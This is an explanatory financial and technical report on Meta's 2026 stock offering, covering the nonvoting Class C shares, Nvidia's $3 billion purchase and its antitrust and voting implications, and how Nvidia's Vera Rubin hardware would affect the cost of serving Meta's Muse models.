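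Selling shares was a big change for Meta, which had long paid for most of its investments itself. Hoffman reports that it had not issued new stock since 2013, presumably not counting the shares it regularly gives employees. It now planned to raise up to $97.5 billion, $60 billion of it from 2027 onward.

### How the cash surplus disappeared

Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.6 billion, 26% more than a year earlier. Operating income, the profit before interest and tax, fell 37% to $12.99 billion because Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That would have been an 11% increase. But even without the settlement, costs rose about 36%, much faster than revenue.

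The settlement explains the lower profit but little of the missing cash. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of the settlement in annual installments over 10 years, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). If the installments are equal, that is about $1.3 billion a year.

Capital expenditure explains much more. Free cash flow in the third quarter, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was $32.79 billion − $34.91 billion = −$2.12 billion. The table compares this with two earlier quarters. It uses Gerut's figures for capital expenditure and free cash flow, and adds them to get cash from operations.

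| Billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 30.0 | 31.8 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.4 | 31.0 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta's quarterly cash from operations grew by about $2.8 billion over the year, while its quarterly capital expenditure on data centers and chips grew by about $15.5 billion, more than five times as much.

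Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, after raising the bottom of the range from $130 billion. Four quarters like the third would produce about $131 billion in cash, leaving a small shortfall of $4 billion to $14 billion a year. Meta could cover that from its savings for more than five years, so 2026 spending alone can't explain a plan to raise up to $97.5 billion.

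### The bills to come

By the end of September, Meta had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, up from about $700 billion in July. The most detailed breakdown is in 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). The article is AI-generated, but its total matches the one Reuters reported.

About $355.7 billion is for leases that have not yet started on data centers and energy facilities. Another $454.5 billion is for purchases that Meta generally can't cancel, such as cloud computing, electricity and the manufacture of smart glasses. The rest is for up to $14.7 billion of additional cloud services. The leases and purchases together totaled $420.6 billion at the end of March, so they nearly doubled in six months.

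Much of this money isn't due for years, and some of the leases don't begin until 2036. But about $121.4 billion is due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion in the previous quarter's filing. That is close to the $131 billion a year that Meta's operations were producing. The comparison somewhat overstates the strain, because electricity and cloud services are largely operating costs, which Meta subtracts in calculating cash from operations. But the $121.4 billion also excludes everything Meta had yet to order for 2027.

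Meta concluded in late 2025 that it needed outside capital, according to Gerut's *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (2026). In May 2026, managers showed the board three scenarios suggesting that Meta might have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars from outside over the next several years, possibly beginning that fall. This was a potential need and didn't commit Meta to any sale, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) points out.

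Competition for investors' money gave Meta a reason to hurry. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a filing in which a special committee of Meta's directors acknowledged that the company had enough capital for the moment, but wanted to raise more before rivals could "saturate various funding options". The committee named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies already drawing on the same investors. The concern seems reasonable, since Melissa Otto of S&P Global expected technology companies' capital expenditure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. On October 22, four days before Nvidia announced its investment, Jensen Huang told CNBC that demand for capital was much greater than the supply.

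Meta also faced a $25 billion penalty, which a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay on October 21 in a privacy case. Interest on the penalty is 15% a year, or about $3.75 billion. Meta plans to appeal and has set aside an undisclosed amount. If upheld, the penalty would use up about 30% of Meta's cash and securities. It can't have been the original reason for the share sale, though, because Meta had been planning for months to raise money.

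### Cash, debt or equity

Meta can pay for data centers from cash without borrowing or issuing shares, but it can't spend the same money on buying back stock, which used to offset the shares it gave employees. It bought back $26.3 billion of stock in 2025, but by October 2026 it had bought none for four quarters in a row. In the first nine months of 2026, it recorded $21 billion in stock-based pay. Because Meta had stopped offsetting the dilution from employee shares, existing shareholders were already helping to pay for the data centers before the October sale.

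Borrowing would leave Meta's ownership unchanged, but Meta would have to pay interest and repay the loan even if the data centers earned nothing. At an assumed 5% interest rate, borrowing $97.5 billion would cost about $4.9 billion a year before tax. Meta could afford that, though the loan would more than double its long-term debt.

Interest on debt can grow quickly. CoreWeave, a much smaller company that rents out AI computing power, had a net interest expense of $1.18 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and had $35.6 billion of principal to repay. Meta is a much safer borrower and should pay a lower rate.

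Meta never has to repay money it raises by selling common stock, or pay interest on it. But issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders, because each share then represents a smaller portion of the company. Meta's profit and earnings per share imply that it had about 2.58 billion shares. Raising $97.5 billion at October's price of $625 would require 156 million new shares, so someone who owned 1% of Meta before the sale would own about 0.94% afterward. If Meta eventually raised $300 billion at the same price, the stake would be about 0.84%.

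Whether dilution makes shareholders poorer depends on how much Meta earns with the money it raises, since they still own part of the company that receives it. Excluding the settlement charge, Meta earned $7.40 a share in the third quarter, or $29.60 at an annual rate. To keep earnings per share at that level, each $625 it raises has to produce $29.60 a year, a return of 4.7% after tax. That return must be calculated after the cost of replacing chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

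By this measure, equity wasn't obviously cheaper than debt. After tax at Meta's third-quarter rate of 24%, a 5% loan would cost 3.8% a year. But unlike lenders, shareholders don't have to be repaid on a fixed date, and they bear the loss if returns are poor. That makes equity a sensible choice for a company unsure when its investments will pay off.

### How Meta compares with its rivals

Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $84.75 billion in equity in June 2026. Meta's $97.5 billion plan is larger, but Meta had priced only $37.5 billion of it by the end of October, less than half of Alphabet's total. Meta was spending more than it earned, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) found that the AI buildout had similarly hurt the cash flow of other hyperscalers.

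Some companies lease what they need instead. An investment firm or its affiliate pays for the equipment or building, and the technology company rents it. SpaceX has made such a deal with an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo. The technology company avoids a large upfront payment but commits to years of rent, which also covers the investor's profit. For its shareholders, a long lease that it can't cancel is therefore a lot like debt.

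Meta, too, has large commitments that don't yet appear as debt on its balance sheet. Its leases that have not begun total $355.7 billion, more than four times its $80.92 billion of long-term debt, so the debt figure alone greatly understates what Meta has promised to pay. Larry McDonald, a Wall Street strategist, estimated that Meta's off-balance-sheet financing had grown from about $35 billion to about $600 billion, according to 金融界.

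### Shares without votes

The $60 billion part of the plan depends on a new kind of share, Class C, which will have no votes. Meta's Class A shares have one vote each. Its Class B shares have 10 votes each and turn into Class A shares when sold. Mark Zuckerberg owns most of the Class B shares, so he controls about 60.6% of the votes while owning about 13.4% of the company.

Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders, sets January 19, 2027 as the date the new class takes effect. Soon afterward, Meta will give every shareholder one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they own. This works much like a stock split and doesn't create wealth. Someone with 100 Class A shares worth $625 each would end up with 100 Class A and 100 Class C shares, each worth around $312.

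Once the Class C shares are trading, Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion of new shares gradually at market prices, through an at-the-market program. It can sell more when the price is high and stop when it is low, and it doesn't have to sell the full $60 billion. But it can't know in advance how much it will raise or when.

Investors may pay less for a Class C share because it has no vote. Meta hopes that giving the shares to everyone first will create an active market and keep the discount small. If Class C shares traded 5% below Class A shares, Meta would have to issue about 5% more of them to raise the same amount, further diluting existing shareholders.

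Meta could also use Class C shares for acquisitions and to recruit AI researchers, as Hoffman (2026) explains in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*. But their main attraction for Zuckerberg is that they let him keep control. He told the special committee that he wouldn't support a significant equity sale that reduced his voting power.

Zuckerberg's voting majority wasn't in immediate danger. He has 60.6% of Meta's roughly 5.6 billion votes, so the company could issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares before he lost his majority. At $625 each, those shares would raise about $750 billion, close to the $700 billion that Gerut found in Meta's filing. If Meta raised the entire $97.5 billion with Class A shares, he would still have about 59% of the votes.

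Zuckerberg therefore didn't need nonvoting shares to stay in charge under the $97.5 billion plan. Nonvoting shares matter more if Meta goes on to raise several hundred billion dollars, or if he wants to sell much of his own stake.

### What Zuckerberg can sell

Zuckerberg will receive Class C shares like other shareholders, but the Founder Alignment Agreement limits how he can sell them. According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), he can sell 20% of them freely, while the other 80% are "stapled" to his voting shares. To sell a stapled share, he generally also has to sell a voting share or convert a Class B share into a Class A share, which reduces his votes by nine.

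Every quarter, the agreement releases 2.5% of his original Class C shares from the restriction, as long as he works full-time as an executive or as executive chair. Releasing the full 80% takes 32 quarters, or eight years. If he leaves, the releases stop, but he keeps the shares. *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) describes this less precisely as a requirement that he stay for eight years.

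Zuckerberg should receive roughly 340 million Class C shares, and the 20% he can sell at once would be worth about $21 billion at $312 each. That is more than the $12 billion he might owe under a proposed California wealth tax, as reported by Gioino (2026) in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*. The tax was on the state's ballot on November 3, and Zuckerberg had told directors that he might leave California. After eight years, he could sell all the Class C shares from the first dividend, cutting his ownership from 13.4% to about 6.7% without losing any votes.

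Entities connected with Zuckerberg held 56.1% of the votes and approved the change in writing on October 20, so Meta didn't need a shareholder meeting and other shareholders had no say. The special committee met 33 times over eight months and at one point discussed resigning, which suggests that its members did more than approve whatever Zuckerberg wanted. Still, they were negotiating with Zuckerberg, who could elect the entire board.

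Union pension funds and other investors sued in Delaware to stop the plan, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. They argue that it would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock while securing his control of the company. Facebook's *Preserving Founder-Led Structure to Focus on the Long Term* (2016) defended a similar plan for nonvoting shares, which the company dropped in 2017 after shareholders sued. If the new lawsuit succeeds, Meta could still raise money by selling Class A shares, but the $60 billion program would need a new design and Zuckerberg's support.

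### Is the money likely to earn enough?

The investment bank William Blair expects Meta's spending to bring good returns over the long term. The best evidence is advertising revenue, which is growing by more than 25% a year, and Meta credits its AI models with part of that growth. If its new data centers improve ads as much as the earlier ones apparently did, a 4.7% return looks achievable. Selling shares early also protects Meta from having to raise money in a hurry later, when investors may have less to invest or want a lower price.

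The next few hundred billion dollars Meta spends could earn much less than the first, especially if much of the money goes to Muse, which is expensive to run and brings in little revenue so far. The October sale probably won't be the last. The bank TD Cowen expects Meta to keep issuing stock or bonds for several years, according to 金融界. Investors who accept a 6% dilution now may therefore face more before they know whether the first round earned a good return.

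Investors were uneasy before Meta announced the sale. Its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading after its third-quarter results on October 21, but ended the next day down 7%. Phillips saw the fall as a sign of growing concern about spending on data centers. Meta had also declined to forecast its capital expenditure for 2027, so investors who bought shares the following week didn't know how much it would spend that year.

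## How does the share sale work, and what did Nvidia get for $3 billion?

If all of Nvidia's $3 billion went into common stock, Nvidia bought a little under 0.2% of Meta and less than 0.1% of the votes. It was one of many buyers in a public offering, and it announced no special rights.

The sale consisted of $25 billion of Class A common stock (40 million shares at $625) and $12.5 billion of preferred stock (250 million depositary shares at $50). Meta was due to receive the money for the preferred stock, a third of the $37.5 billion total, when the offering closed in October, but it may wait almost 13 months for the money from the common stock.

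### The preferred stock

Preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders, both when a company pays dividends and if it fails. Meta chose mandatory convertible preferred stock, which usually pays a fixed dividend and must convert into common stock by a set date. Unlike a bond, this stock therefore never requires Meta to repay the $12.5 billion in cash.

Each depositary share is one twentieth of a preferred share, according to Meta's launch notice. At $50 per depositary share, a whole preferred share costs $1,000, and the 250 million depositary shares represent 12.5 million preferred shares. Companies often divide preferred stock this way because a $50 security is easier to trade than a $1,000 one.

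Meta also expected to give the underwriters (the banks that sell the stock to investors) 30 days to buy up to 37.5 million more depositary shares, in case they sold more than the original 250 million. Buying all 37.5 million would add about $1.9 billion and bring the total for the two offerings to about $39.4 billion.

The number of common shares that a preferred share turns into normally depends on the stock price at conversion. The table shows this for a $1,000 preferred share, assuming a starting price of $625 and an upper threshold 20% higher, at $750. These proportions are typical of such stock but are not Meta's actual terms.

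| Meta's share price at conversion | Common shares received | Their value | Value of $1,000 of common stock bought at $625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.60 | $800 | $800 |
| $625 | 1.60 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $700 | 1.43 | $1,000 | $1,120 |
| $750 | 1.33 | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| $900 | 1.33 | $1,200 | $1,440 |

If the stock falls, the preferred shareholder loses as much as a common shareholder. If it rises, the preferred shareholder gets none of the first 20% of the gain and only part of any gain beyond that. Investors accept this because the preferred dividend is usually much higher than the common one, and they collect it until the conversion date, typically about three years after the sale.

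Meta benefits by getting cash now and delaying some of the dilution, as 杨 explains. On the assumed terms, the preferred stock would eventually convert into 16.7 million to 20 million common shares, adding less than 1% to Meta's existing 2.58 billion. The lower Meta's stock price, the more new shares it has to issue.

### The forward sale, step by step

Meta sold the common stock through forward sale agreements. In a forward sale, a company fixes the price of new shares now but issues them later. Investors want their shares immediately, so banks borrow existing ones to sell in the meantime. EconoTimes identifies the banks as Morgan Stanley Capital Services and Goldman Sachs. The sale works like this:

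1. The two banks, or their affiliates, borrow Meta shares from investors who already own them. Large funds often lend out shares in return for a fee.
2. The banks supply 40 million shares to the underwriters, who sell them to the public at $625.
3. The underwriters keep their fee and pass the rest of the money to the banks. Meta receives nothing at this point, and its total number of shares stays the same.
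4. On one or more dates up to November 19, 2027, Meta issues new shares and delivers them to the banks. In return, the banks pay Meta about $24.9 billion.
5. The banks give the new shares to the investors who lent them the old ones.

Meta's $24.9 billion works out to about $622.50 a share. The remaining $2.50 or so per share, roughly $100 million in total, is the underwriters' fee. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also underwrote the deal, so they were on both sides of step 2.

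The banks take little risk on Meta's stock price because they owe 40 million shares to the lenders and Meta owes them the same number.

The price in such an agreement normally changes a little over time. Because the banks hold the money until Meta delivers its shares, they usually credit the company with interest, minus a fee. They also subtract dividends, which they have to pass on to the investors who lent the shares. Waiting therefore needn't cost Meta much. If it waited a year, with a net interest rate of 3% and the common dividend still at $2.10 a year, the price would rise from $622.50 to about $639, and Meta would receive about $25.6 billion.

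EconoTimes reports that Meta plans to settle by delivering shares. Forward sale agreements usually let the company settle in cash instead, in which case it issues no new shares and one side pays the other the difference between the market price and the forward price. If Meta's stock were at $700 and the forward price were still $622.50, Meta would owe the banks $77.50 a share, or $3.1 billion. If the stock were at $550, the banks would owe Meta $2.9 billion. Either way, Meta would not get its $24.9 billion. Since Meta needs money for data centers, settling in cash would make little sense unless its plans changed a great deal.

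The delay suits Meta's finances fairly well. Meta had large cash reserves, so it didn't need another $25 billion that week, and its bigger bills come in 2027. The forward sale let it fix a price before then and put off the dilution until it wanted the cash. In exchange, Meta gave up the chance to sell those shares for more if the price rose.

### Did Nvidia's money go straight to Meta?

The answer depends on which stock Nvidia bought, and Nvidia's announcement leaves that open. The table shows the two simplest possibilities.

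| | All common stock | All depositary shares |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $625 | $50 |
| Number bought with $3 billion | 4.8 million | 60 million |
| Portion of that offering | 12% | 24% |
| Who receives the money at closing | The banks | Meta |
| When Meta receives cash | By November 19, 2027 | At closing |
| Votes before conversion | 4.8 million | Normally none |

Common stock seems more likely, because that offering was twice as large and a $3 billion order would take up less of it. In that case, Nvidia's money went through the underwriters to Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs rather than directly to Meta, and Nvidia received shares the banks had borrowed from other investors. The new shares that Meta issues later will go to those lenders.

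Selling the shares through banks mainly affects when Meta gets paid. The banks agreed to pay Meta $24.9 billion because they could sell 40 million shares to investors such as Nvidia. Nvidia's part of that is about $2.99 billion after the underwriters' fee. Companies usually choose their own settlement date in these agreements, so Meta may be able to collect the money well before the deadline. But it probably did not have an extra $3 billion from Nvidia to spend in November 2026.

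### How large is the stake?

If Nvidia bought 4.8 million common shares, it owns about 0.19% of Meta's 2.58 billion shares. That stake will fall to about 0.18% when Meta delivers the 40 million new shares. The stake is small because Meta was worth about $1.6 trillion at $625 a share.

Nvidia's portion of the votes is smaller still, because Zuckerberg's Class B shares have 10 votes each. The total number of votes follows from Meta's notice to shareholders, in which 315,826,951 Class B shares carry about 56.1% of the voting power:

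- Votes from those Class B shares: 315,826,951 × 10 = about 3.16 billion
- All votes: 3.16 billion ÷ 0.561 = about 5.63 billion
- Nvidia's portion: 4.8 million ÷ 5.63 billion = about 0.085%

That is roughly one vote in every 1,170. Zuckerberg has 60.6% of the votes, about 700 times Nvidia's share, so he would win any ordinary shareholder vote even if every other shareholder sided with Nvidia.

Dividend income from the shares is also small. Meta's common stock paid a quarterly dividend of $0.525 a share in June 2026, which Meta (2026) had announced the month before. On 4.8 million shares, that comes to $2.5 million a quarter, or about $10 million a year. Based on its latest quarterly profit, Nvidia earns $2.5 million in about five minutes. Nearly all of Nvidia's return will have to come from a rise in Meta's stock price.

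Nvidia should also receive 4.8 million nonvoting Class C shares if it still owns its common stock when Meta distributes them. Meta's agreement with Zuckerberg requires it to distribute the shares within five business days of January 19, 2027, so by January 26. The price of a Class A share should roughly halve at that point, which will make Nvidia's investment harder to follow, but the extra shares won't make Nvidia richer.

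### Did Nvidia get any special rights?

Nvidia's one-sentence statement about the investment mentions no board seat, special rights or promise to hold the shares for a minimum period. Nvidia also seems to have paid the market price, since *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the interest from Nvidia and two other chip makers as being "at the public price".

This is to be expected in a public offering, where everyone buys the same security. A company that wants to give one investor a board seat or a veto usually sells that investor stock privately under a separate contract. US securities rules generally stop investors from reselling privately sold stock to the public for at least six months. Stock from a public offering has no such restriction, so Nvidia could sell its shares at any time unless it signed a lock-up agreement (a promise not to sell for a set period).

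It could also do so quietly, because US rules require a prompt public filing from an investor that owns more than 5% of a company's voting stock, and Nvidia owns far less.

Nvidia has influence over Meta because it decides which customers get scarce chips first. That gives it much more sway with Meta's chief executive than its 0.085% of the votes.

### Would antitrust regulators need to approve it?

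Nvidia probably can't complete the purchase immediately. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before certain large purchases, including of shares, and then usually to wait 30 days. The rule can apply once a buyer would hold more than about $134 million of another company's voting stock, and Nvidia is investing $3 billion.

However, the law exempts a buyer that will hold no more than 10% of the voting stock and is buying "solely for the purpose of investment". Nvidia is easily below 10%. The second condition means that the buyer doesn't intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. An investor that wanted a board seat or a direct competitor would have trouble meeting it. Nvidia is mainly Meta's supplier, but Meta also designs its own AI chips, so a strict regulator could question whether Nvidia qualifies.

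Nvidia seems to have relied on an exemption, because the sale was due to close three days after Nvidia announced it. That left no time for a 30-day wait unless Nvidia had already notified the authorities.

If Nvidia bought the preferred stock, the notification rules would normally apply later. Buying convertible stock that doesn't yet carry a vote requires no notification, but converting it into voting shares can require one.

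### Did Meta need Nvidia as a buyer?

Investors ordered about five times as much common stock as Meta was selling, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by 杨. That implies orders of about $125 billion for $25 billion of stock. Demand for the preferred stock was also several times the amount available.

If Nvidia's $3 billion was part of those common stock orders, it made up about 2.4% of them, and Meta would still have had about $122 billion of orders without it. Order books exaggerate demand because investors who expect to receive only part of what they request often ask for more than they want. But even half of the orders would have been enough to sell the stock two and a half times over.

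Nvidia may have helped less directly, by making some other investors more willing to buy. Meta disclosed the chip makers' interest on Monday, before it set the price, so investors knew that a company as rich and well informed as Nvidia might join them. The effect can't be measured from the published figures, but it was probably modest, since Meta is so well known that most fund managers already had an opinion of it.

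Meta had little difficulty raising $37.5 billion. Ryan Lee of the fund provider Direxion told MarketWatch that day that the capital needed for the AI buildout was no longer widely available, which may be true of the industry as a whole.

The buyers were mostly large institutions. The 15 biggest allocations made up about 70% of the common stock, or 28 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million each. If Nvidia received 4.8 million shares, its allocation was about two and a half times that average, so it was probably among the largest buyers. More than half of the stock went to long-term investors and existing Meta shareholders, who are less likely to sell in the first few days.

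### What has happened to the share price?

The $625 price was 2.7% below Meta's closing price on Friday, October 23, the last before the announcement. That puts Friday's close at about $642. Companies usually discount large share sales because buyers want some reward for taking so much stock at once.

Most of this discount had disappeared by the time Meta set the price. The stock fell 1.9% on Monday, to about $630, so the $625 that investors agreed to pay that night was only about 0.8% below the latest market price. On Tuesday, the stock fell another 1.6% and closed at $620, below the sale price.

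Earnings Feed's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a page of market data, lists Meta's stock at $628.96 on November 27, with a 30-day range of $560.84 to $641.69. InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026) gives an average price of $630.99 for shares that Meta's chief operating officer planned to sell on November 30. The table shows what these prices would mean for 4.8 million common shares bought at $625.

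| Date | Meta's share price | Value of 4.8 million shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | $620.00 | $2.98 billion | −$24 million |
| Lowest price in the 30 days to November 27 | $560.84 | $2.69 billion | −$308 million |
| November 27 | $628.96 | $3.02 billion | +$19 million |
| November 30 | $630.99 | $3.03 billion | +$29 million |

By the end of November, Nvidia had roughly broken even on paper. The early fall is weak evidence that investors disliked the deal, because selling 40 million shares at once tends to push a price down, as does the prospect of up to $60 billion more in 2027. Some buyers of convertible stock also sell the company's common shares to protect themselves against a fall, which adds to the downward pressure for a few days.

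US accounting rules generally require companies to revalue listed shares every quarter and include the change in their profit. Even the largest loss in the table, $308 million, would have reduced Nvidia's latest quarterly net income by only about 0.5%.

### Did the purchase go through?

The preferred stock sale, which was due to close on October 29, appears to have gone through. By late November, Earnings Feed's page listed a second Nasdaq ticker for Meta, METAM, which is presumably the symbol for the depositary shares. They would hardly have a regular Nasdaq listing if Meta had never issued them. The common stock sale is also unlikely to have failed, given the demand for the shares.

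Nvidia's own accounts will take longer to show the investment. Its third quarter ended four days before the planned closing, so the balance sheet it published in November cannot include the stock. The stock can first appear in the balance sheet for the quarter ending in January 2027.

Nvidia also has to report its holdings in US-listed companies every quarter on Form 13F. The report for the quarter ending in December is normally due by mid-February. If Nvidia still owns the stock at the end of December, the filing should show how many shares it holds and whether they are common or preferred.

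## What would Vera Rubin systems do for Muse?

Moving from Blackwell to Vera Rubin would probably cut the cost of Muse's tokens by a third to two thirds. Nvidia claims a 90% cut, but that figure compares Vera Rubin with the first Blackwell racks on tasks that need very fast answers. Most of the saving would come from faster memory, because a GPU spends much of its time waiting for data while generating an answer.

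### The parts of a Vera Rubin system

The Rubin GPU does most of the calculation. According to Nvidia's specifications, it has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes (TB) a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processor.

Rubin can do 35 quadrillion operations a second (35 petaflops) on numbers stored in 4 bits each. Such short numbers take little memory and are quick to multiply, but they are less precise. Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops for inference but marks that figure as "sparse", which means it assumes that Rubin can skip part of the arithmetic, for instance by treating two of every four values in a calculation as zero. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia has published no data on how much accuracy this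 loses. The safer figure is therefore 35 petaflops.

The Vera CPU has 88 cores, each of which can run programs on its own. Aubrey, Nvidia's director of technical marketing, says the CPU's main job is to move data and coordinate work so that the GPUs stay busy.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's NVLink connects every GPU in the rack to every other one, so software can treat the rack almost as one GPU with 20.7 TB of memory. Spectrum-X Ethernet connects the racks to each other. Each GPU has nearly seven times as much bandwidth to the rest of its rack as to the outside, so engineers try to keep each copy of a model inside one rack. BlueField-4 handles networking, storage and security.

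The table compares the main parts with the Blackwell generation. It uses Nvidia's current figures for the Rubin GPU and mostly Aubrey's for the rest. Network equipment makers count in terabits (Tb), and eight terabits make one terabyte.

| | Blackwell generation | Vera Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Up to 288 GB | 288 GB | None |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 times |
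| 4-bit arithmetic, training | 10 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 3.5 times |
| 4-bit arithmetic, inference | 10 petaflops | 50 petaflops (sparse) | 5 times |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.7 times |
| CPU cores | 72 | 88 | 1.2 times |
| CPU memory | 480 GB | 1.5 TB | 3.1 times |
| Link between CPU and GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Ethernet switch chip | 51.2 Tb/s | 102.4 Tb/s | 2 times |
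| BlueField network speed | 0.4 Tb/s | 0.8 Tb/s | 2 times |

The gain in arithmetic speed is smaller over Nvidia's GB300 racks than over the original GB200, because the GB300 uses later, faster Blackwell chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post that separates Nvidia's specifications from its marketing claims, puts the gain over GB300 at 1.6 to 5 times.

Nvidia has lowered two of the most important Rubin figures since it presented the platform in January 2026. It cut the GPU's memory bandwidth by 12.7% from 22 TB a second and its NVLink bandwidth by 16.7% from 3.6 TB a second, as PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported on November 2. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, describes a quiet edit to the specification sheet. Nvidia had responded publicly by October 29, three days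 after it announced the Meta deal, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). Articles from earlier in the year, including Aubrey's, still have the old numbers.

At the same time, Nvidia raised one figure, the rack's network bandwidth, from 28.8 to 32.4 TB a second. One BlueField-4 in each of the rack's 18 trays would add exactly that difference, so Nvidia may only have changed what it counts.

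### How many has Nvidia shipped?

Nvidia was selling Vera Rubin systems in large quantities by late 2026. They brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia doesn't publish a price per rack, but even at $10 million each, a deliberately high guess, $20 billion would buy 2,000 racks, or 144,000 GPUs.

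### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles each request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can process thousands of them together. It reads each model parameter from memory and uses it for many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

In the second phase, called decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the text before it. For every new token, the GPU has to read the parameters from memory again, and it does very little arithmetic with each one, so memory bandwidth usually limits decoding speed.

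Meta hasn't published the design of its largest Muse models, so this example uses a hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 50 GB. Reading a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. The last prompt in the dental appointment example is 30,000 tokens long, and reading a prompt of that length would take about 6 quadrillion operations. A Rubin GPU running at its full 35 petaflops would finish in 0.17 seconds, but it would take longer in practice because GPUs rarely reach their rated speed.

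Writing a 300-token answer means reading at least 50 GB of parameters 300 times, or 15,000 GB in total. At 19.2 TB a second, this takes about 0.8 seconds. So the model takes more than four times as long to write 300 tokens as to read 30,000.

### How much memory the context takes

Engineers call the stored calculations for earlier text the KV cache. "KV" stands for key and value, two lists of numbers that each layer of the model saves for every token. (The model uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to get information from them.) Each layer has several "heads" that save their own lists. For a standard design, the memory needed is:

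**Context memory in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens**

The 2 is there because the model saves both a key and a value. If the hypothetical model has 80 layers and 8 KV heads, with 128 numbers per head and one byte per number, each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1 = 163,840 bytes. A token is about four characters of text, so the model's working data is about 40,000 times larger than the text.

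At that rate, a context of 30,000 tokens takes 4.9 GB. A Rubin GPU has 238 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for 48 such contexts. Many newer models compress the KV cache or have some layers that keep only recent tokens. Meta may well do the same, so each Muse context could take much less memory.

### How fast the model can write

To write each token, the GPU has to read both the parameters and the user's context. That sets an upper limit on speed:

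**Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

For one user with a 30,000-token context, the GPU reads 50 + 4.9 = 54.9 GB per token. Rubin's limit is 19,200 ÷ 54.9 = 350 tokens a second, compared with 146 for a Blackwell GPU. At the bandwidth Nvidia advertised in January, Rubin's limit would have been 401.

Writing 350 tokens a second for a single user would use less than 1% of Rubin's arithmetic capacity, so companies serve users in batches. The GPU reads the parameters once to write one token for each user in the batch, but it still has to read every user's context, because each is different. The table shows the limits for the hypothetical model.

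| Users in the batch | Data read for each round of tokens | Blackwell, tokens/s per user | Rubin, tokens/s per user | Blackwell, total tokens/s | Rubin, total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9 GB | 146 | 350 | 146 | 350 |
| 10 | 99.2 GB | 81 | 194 | 807 | 1,936 |
| 40 | 246.6 GB | 32 | 78 | 1,298 | 3,114 |

With the same number of users, Rubin is 2.4 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two bandwidths. But a company usually wants to give each user a certain speed and serve as many people as it can. At 80 tokens a second per user, the Blackwell GPU can serve 10 users and the Rubin GPU 38, almost four times as many. At 200 tokens a second, the Blackwell GPU can't serve even one. The advantage of faster memory grows with the speed that users need, so Nvidia can get a much larger multiple by choosing a high speed for its comparison.

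### Why an agent needs more than GPUs

While an agent waits for a tool, the GPU can serve other users, but the agent's 4.9 GB context still has to be stored. Storing one such context for each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users would take 12,300 TB, equal to all the GPU memory in nearly 600 Vera Rubin racks, not counting the memory needed for the models themselves.

It makes more sense to move idle contexts to cheaper memory. The CPUs in a rack have up to 54 TB of memory, and their link to the GPUs could return a 4.9 GB context in about 5 milliseconds at full speed. Nvidia also sells a storage rack built around BlueField-4 that keeps contexts on flash drives, as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* explains. Fetching the same context from that rack would take about 50 milliseconds at BlueField-4's full network speed. Recalculating it would take Rubin at least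 0.17 seconds, more than three times as long, and would keep the GPU from other work.

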